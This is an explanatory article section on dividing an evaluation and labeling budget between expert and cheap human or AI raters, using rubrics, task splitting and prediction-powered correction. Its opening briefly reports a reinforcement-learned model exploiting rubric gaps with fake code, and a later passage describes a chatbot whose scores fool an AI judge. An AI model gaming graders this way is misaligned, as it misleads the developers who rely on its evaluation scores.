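A rubric misses any error that its author didn't think of. An answer could get full marks for warning about ibuprofen and referring the user to a pharmacist, even if it then suggested naproxen, a similar painkiller that also raises the bleeding risk. A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit such a gap, as happened with fake code in Egashira and colleagues' experiment.

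Mistakes in the rubric also do more harm than mistakes in labels. If an expert mislabels 5% of items at random, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, but a wrong criterion affects the score of every answer it applies to, however many the developer grades. Paying a second expert to check a $96 rubric is therefore usually better value than paying for a check of a $25 label.

Grading errors add up too. If a grader judges each of four criteria correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right for only 81% of answers.

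### Leaving experts only the hard part

Some labels combine several judgments, and only one of them may need an expert. In *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation*, Gandhi and Strubell (2026) argue that the strongest rater should find the things that need a label and cheaper raters can fill in the details. If the first rater misses something, nobody later can label it.

Their example is marking technical terms in a text. A passage of 100 words contains 5,050 possible phrases. If an expert has marked a position inside a term, and no term is longer than 20 characters, at most 210 choices remain for where the term starts and ends. In Gandhi and Strubell's earlier work, a model learned to find these boundaries from 100 to 200 example sentences. In another task, people marked every mention of a person or thing in little more than half the time they took to mark the mentions and also record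 which ones referred to the same person or thing.

One proposal is to assign each part of the task to the cheapest rater that does it well enough on an expert-labelled sample. If the total cost is over budget, the developer can train a cheap rater on a better rater's labels for some parts. The calculation behind this proposal optimistically assumes that the cheap rater becomes as good as the better one.

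The same idea could apply to a long medical answer that takes a physician an hour to judge, which costs $192.50. Suppose instead that the physician spends 10 minutes marking the claims that matter, and a non-expert spends 30 minutes checking them in a reference work. At the earlier wages and fees, this costs $46. But if the physician marks 95% of the false claims and the non-expert recognises 90% of those, together they catch only 85.5% of the false claims.

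Splitting a labeling task into parts isn't always worthwhile. Each rater has to read the material again, and mistakes in one part carry over into the next. Gandhi and Strubell's evidence comes from marking up text, so it is unclear how well the approach works for judging chatbot answers.

### When cheap raters are confidently wrong

Suppose nearly all the cheap raters, human and AI, believe that food makes ibuprofen safe with warfarin. Each method then depends on the experts in a different way:

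| Method | What experts supply | What happens to the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Verified examples | A varied set of checked labels | AI labellers may correct it on items similar to a checked one |
| Routing | Calibration labels, then labels for doubtful items | It reaches an expert only if it is common enough to lower the thresholds |
| Learned reliability | Nothing, or a few labels for choosing settings | Training may trust the raters who get it right less |
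| Rubrics | Written criteria | Graders can catch it in every answer if a criterion covers it |

Estimating each rater's reliability during training is the weakest protection here, because it treats agreement with the model as a sign of quality. If the model has learned the false belief from most of the raters, a pharmacist's correct labels will look like errors. A developer who knows which raters are pharmacists should set their reliability to a fixed, high value instead.

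Verified examples and routing both depend on what the expert sample includes, and a random sample can easily miss a rare topic. But a pharmacist writing a rubric can list the false belief about food without having seen anyone make that mistake.

A developer can use the same expert labels for two of these methods if calibration comes first. For example, the developer can calibrate routing thresholds on 400 random expert labels and later give those labels to AI models as examples. If the models receive the labels before calibration, they can copy the answers, and their measured error rate will be too low.

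## How should a budget for evaluation be split?

A developer evaluates a model to get an accurate number, such as how often people prefer it to its predecessor, or to rank several models correctly. Biased labels harm evaluation more directly than training, because a trained model may not learn its raters' bias. If cheap raters favor a confident tone and this adds 5 points to a chatbot's win rate, as in the earlier example, buying more of their labels won't remove the error.

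Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, had a cheap AI judge score five chatbot set-ups on 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 as the trusted rater. In 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals they calculated from the judge's raw scores never contained the true value.

Bias often differs between models, and Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can then even reverse their ranking. Suppose an AI judge answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and marks other models by whether they agree with it. Model A is right wherever the judge is right and on half of the other questions, so its accuracy is 90%. Model B is always right. The judge agrees with A on 90% of questions, because they share some mistakes, but with B on only 80%.

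Using experts alone avoids this problem but leaves a lot of uncertainty. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026, the human votes on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, were consistent with the top model ranking anywhere from 1st to 29th.

### Correcting the cheap scores

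A developer can have cheap raters score every item and experts score a random sample of the same items. Comparing the two sets of scores on that sample shows how far off the cheap scores are.

Suppose cheap raters prefer a new chatbot to the old one on 56% of all items. On the items that experts also scored, the cheap raters prefer it on 57% and the experts on 52%. The cheap raters overstate the new chatbot's win rate by 5 points, so the corrected rate for all items is 51%.

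For a single item, let G be the cheap score and H the expert score, each 1 for the new chatbot and 0 for the old. Let ξ be 1 if an expert scores the item and 0 if not. The item contributes

G + (H − G) × ξ/p

to the average. The correction H − G has a probability p of being included and counts 1/p times when it is, so on average it counts exactly once. The expected contribution is therefore G + (H − G) = H, however poor the cheap scores are. Even if the cheap raters were always wrong, the estimate would be unbiased, though noisy. It does inherit any bias of the experts, whose average it estimates.

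This technique is called prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper in Science by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues worked out how to divide a budget when the two kinds of label have different prices.

### The best share for experts

An item's contribution can also be written as H + (H − G)(ξ/p − 1). The last factor averages zero and has a variance of 1/p − 1. If V is the variance of the expert scores and M is the average of (H − G)², the variance per item is

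V + M(1/p − 1) = V − M + M/p.

Each item costs cg + p·ch, where cg is the price of a cheap label and ch the price of an expert one. With a budget B, the developer can afford B/(cg + p·ch) items, so the expected squared error is

(cg + p·ch)(V − M + M/p) / B.

A larger p makes each item more expensive, while a smaller one makes the correction noisier. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

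p* = √(M·cg / ((V − M)·ch)),

which is the formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove. At this share, the cost of reaching a given precision is proportional to (√(M·ch) + √((V − M)·cg))², compared with V·ch for experts alone.

If two chatbots are evenly matched, V is 0.25, and if a cheap rater disagrees with the expert on 9% of items, M is 0.09. With labels at $1 and $25, p* is √(0.09/(0.16 × 25)), or 15%. The cost of reaching a given precision is proportional to (1.5 + 0.4)² = 3.61, which is 42% less than the 6.25 for experts alone. With $10,000, cheap raters can score about 2,105 items and experts can score 316 of them, for a typical error of 1.9 percentage points. Spending the whole budget on 400 expert labels would give a typical error of 2.5 points.

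Experts label only 15% of the items but receive 79% of the money. The share of items falls further if the cheap label comes from an AI model at, say, one cent:

| Disagreement with experts (M) | Expert share, $1 labels | Saving, $1 labels | Expert share, 1-cent labels | Saving, 1-cent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 84% | 0.4% | 95% |
| 5% | 10% | 61% | 1% | 78% |
| 9% | 15% | 42% | 1.5% | 62% |
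| 15% | 24% | 19% | 2.4% | 38% |
| 20% | 40% | 3% | 4% | 18% |

Reducing cheap labels' disagreement with experts from 9% to 1% helps more than making the labels a hundred times cheaper. Even free labels couldn't save more than 1 − M/V, or 64% when M is 0.09, because experts would still have to measure the correction.

### When experts alone are the better buy

Using experts alone becomes the better choice once M reaches V((k − 1)/(k + 1))², where k is the price ratio. In the example, this is 0.213. Angelopoulos and colleagues' rule has experts score everything only once M reaches V·ch/(ch + cg), or 0.24, where the formula for p* reaches 100%. This threshold is slightly higher because the rule still includes the cost of cheap labels, which a developer who uses only experts doesn't need.

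The non-experts in the running example are beyond that limit. They are wrong on 30% of items, so M is about 0.30. Recalibrating their labels helps a little. If a non-expert's vote for the new chatbot means a 70% chance that an expert would agree, the developer can score it as 0.7 instead of 1, and a vote for the old one as 0.3 instead of 0. M then falls to 0.21, and combining expert and non-expert labels saves less than 1% compared with using experts alone. After allowing for the experts' own 5% error, the combination costs slightly more than experts alone.

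Yet under purely random noise, the same non-expert labels were worth five times as much per dollar as expert ones. That calculation assumed a known noise rate and no shared bias. The combined estimate needs neither assumption, but the developer has to pay experts to measure the non-expert raters' errors.

Cheap labels also lose value as the model improves. If the developer is measuring accuracy and the model is right on 95% of items, V is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A cheap rater who disagrees with the experts on 9% of items then makes the estimate worse, unless the developer gives the cheap scores less weight. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to do this, which is to multiply every cheap score by a factor λ. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and setting λ to zero ignores the cheap scores.

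With the best λ and an unlimited supply of free scores from the cheap rater, each expert label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) expert labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between cheap and expert scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the cheap rater agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model is right, so cheap scores can then at most double the value of the expert labels. The limit applies to crowd workers as well as AI judges. In tests on MMLU and on a chatbot benchmark, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

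This limit is a problem for a developer that uses an older model to judge its newest one. It doesn't apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, which may be the case when the judge has a rubric that lists what to look for.

### Savings on real data

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on 1,073 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The "expert" was the majority verdict of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash judgments, and the cheap rater was a small Gemma model trained to predict those verdicts. They took V, M and the other settings from comparisons of other chatbots. The method reached a typical error of 5 percentage points for about 40% of what it would have cost with expensive labels alone.

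That version chose which items to send to the expensive rater, but sending a fixed random share also saved a substantial amount. The result is weak evidence about human experts, because both raters were AI models and one had learned to imitate the other. In another test, people judged whether answers were correct and supported by a given document. The cheap rater was an older language model, and the method still beat human labels alone.

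A developer without comparable earlier data has to estimate V and M first. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this by using the expensive rater on the first 200 items, and the gains were smaller. A yes-or-no evaluation never needs more than 100 expert labels to reach an error of 5 points, so starting with 200 makes sense only for a developer who wants a more precise answer. These first labels also count towards the final estimate.

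When several cheap raters have different prices, the best combination depends on the budget. Cowen-Breen and colleagues found that their method mainly used the cheapest AI judges when the budget was small and added better, more expensive ones as the budget grew.

### Choosing items by expected error

Sending a random share of items to an expert treats easy and hard items alike. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the optimal probability of sending an item to an expert is proportional to √u, where u is the expected squared difference between the cheap and expert scores on that item. The expert scores every item whose u is above a certain threshold.

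Suppose u is 0.01 on half the items and 0.17 on the other half, which keeps the average at 0.09. The rule then sends 5% of the easy items and 21% of the hard ones to an expert. This raises the saving from 42% to 55%.

The rule resembles routing, except that every item has some chance of getting an expert label. If the cheap raters are confidently wrong about warfarin, each warfarin question might still have a 5% chance of going to an expert. Each one that does counts twenty times, so the correction is right on average. As with Lin and colleagues' weighted corrections in training, the chance of an expert label shouldn't get too small.

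Predicting where a cheap rater will be wrong is hard in practice. On the ordinary Chatbot Arena sample and the question-answering task, choosing items by estimated uncertainty did only slightly better than choosing them at random. A version that was given the cheap rater's true errors often did much better, so poor uncertainty estimates were limiting the gains. Choosing items at random is a sensible default for most developers.

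Leaderboard operators also choose which pairs of models people compare, often favouring close contests. Sargent and colleagues extend the correction to this case by giving more weight to comparisons that were unlikely to be selected. The method cut costs by up to 53% in simulations. They also prove that operators must keep collecting some human votes on randomly chosen pairs unless the AI judge is perfect.

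### Finding the better of two models

A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better doesn't need an accurate score for either. For this task, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that when labels are noisy, their number is fixed, and each item has two possible answers, labeling many items once beats taking a majority vote of several labels on each of fewer items, provided the budget is large enough. The same advice applies to training when items are free, but it holds more generally for evaluation because no learning method is involved.

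The intuition comes from the square law. If labels are right with probability q, the gap between the two models' measured accuracies is 2q − 1 times the true gap. Taking the majority of three labels per item widens the measured gap by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Labeling three items once each instead shrinks the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

For example, suppose two models have accuracies of 80% and 82%, with independent errors, and the developer has $3,000 to spend on labels. That buys 3,000 non-expert labels that are right 70% of the time. By a normal approximation, the better model scores higher about 79% of the time with one label per item and 74% with three. The same money would buy 120 expert labels, with which the better model would score higher only 64% of the time. Cheap labels can therefore be good for choosing between models even when they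 are useless for measuring either model's accuracy.

The theorem assumes that labels are independent and more likely right than wrong on every item, and that new items cost almost nothing. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings, including small budgets, and found no meaningful exception under their assumptions.

The result can fail if label errors favour the worse model, a case that Dorner and Hardt consider unusual. Only items on which exactly one of the models is right affect the comparison, and the labels must be at least as accurate where the better model is right as where the worse one is. Suppose only the better model is right on 10% of items, and only the worse one on 8%. The worse model's mistakes sound convincing, so non-experts are right on just 60% of the first group, but on 75% of the second. The measured gap is then

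(2 × 0.60 − 1) × 10 − (2 × 0.75 − 1) × 8 = −2 points.

The worse model appears to be 2 points better, and labelling more items makes this wrong result look more certain. Repeated labels can help here because the non-experts are right more than half the time on both groups, but it takes about 40 labels per item to put the better model ahead, which costs more than one expert label. If the non-experts were right less than half the time on the first group, adding more votes would not help. Something like this may have happened when crowd workers and professional translators ranked the same translations differently.

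### Checking each system separately

A correction measured on one model may be wrong for another, because bias can favour one system. Landesberg and Narayan used one chatbot set-up to learn how to convert their judge's scores into GPT-5's, then tested the conversion on the others with a small trusted sample from each. It worked for three of them, including one with a different prompt. It failed for a chatbot instructed to be unhelpful, whose converted scores were still too high.

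Much of the saving also came from reusing one conversion. With trusted labels on 5% of items, the method put pairs of set-ups in the right order 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 throughout. Averaged over all the sample sizes tested, its accuracy was 94%. A developer who skips the check saves a few more labels but risks missing a system that fools the judge.

Correcting for a known bias without trusted labels can backfire. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so a developer might subtract the effect of length from their scores. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), this made it harder to find the best summaries in one dataset, because people had also given the longer summaries higher scores. The same correction helped on a test where length was unrelated to quality. A developer can't tell from the judge's scores alone which case applies.

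### Records with several stages

When an evaluation covers a series of decisions, an expert may not need to read the whole record. In *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026) worked with a charity that visits homeless people and writes a note after each attempted visit. They wanted to use existing notes to estimate how clients would have fared with more frequent visits.

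An AI model can label the notes cheaply, but an untrained one underestimated progress. It found a milestone, such as a completed appointment, in only about 1% of the notes from one year, while human coders found one in 4.6%. Chae and colleagues therefore correct the AI labels with expert ones, as before, but decide separately at each stage whether the expert should keep reading.

The chance that an expert labels a stage is proportional to σ, the typical size of the correction the label would make to the final estimate. σ is large where the AI label leaves the outcome uncertain, and where the record resembles cases that would be common under the new policy. If σ is 0.3 for the first stage of every record and 0.1 for the second, and the budget covers half of all stages, the expert labels 75% of first stages and 25% of second ones. This reduces the variance due to missing expert labels by 40%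 compared with labelling half of each.

In practice, σ varies between records, and the developer has to estimate it, usually from a first batch of expert labels. On the records of 775 clients, the method needed 25% to 31% fewer expert labels than random selection to produce equally narrow confidence intervals, when the budget covered roughly a third to a half of the labels. Selecting records by uncertainty alone achieved little of this reduction, because it ignored how relevant each record was to the new policy.

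Chae and colleagues also applied the method to the first two prompts of conversations on Arena. They estimated how often users would find at least one answer acceptable if the site showed pairs of open models, pairs of closed models and mixed pairs equally often. The method needed 37% to 48% fewer human votes than random selection.
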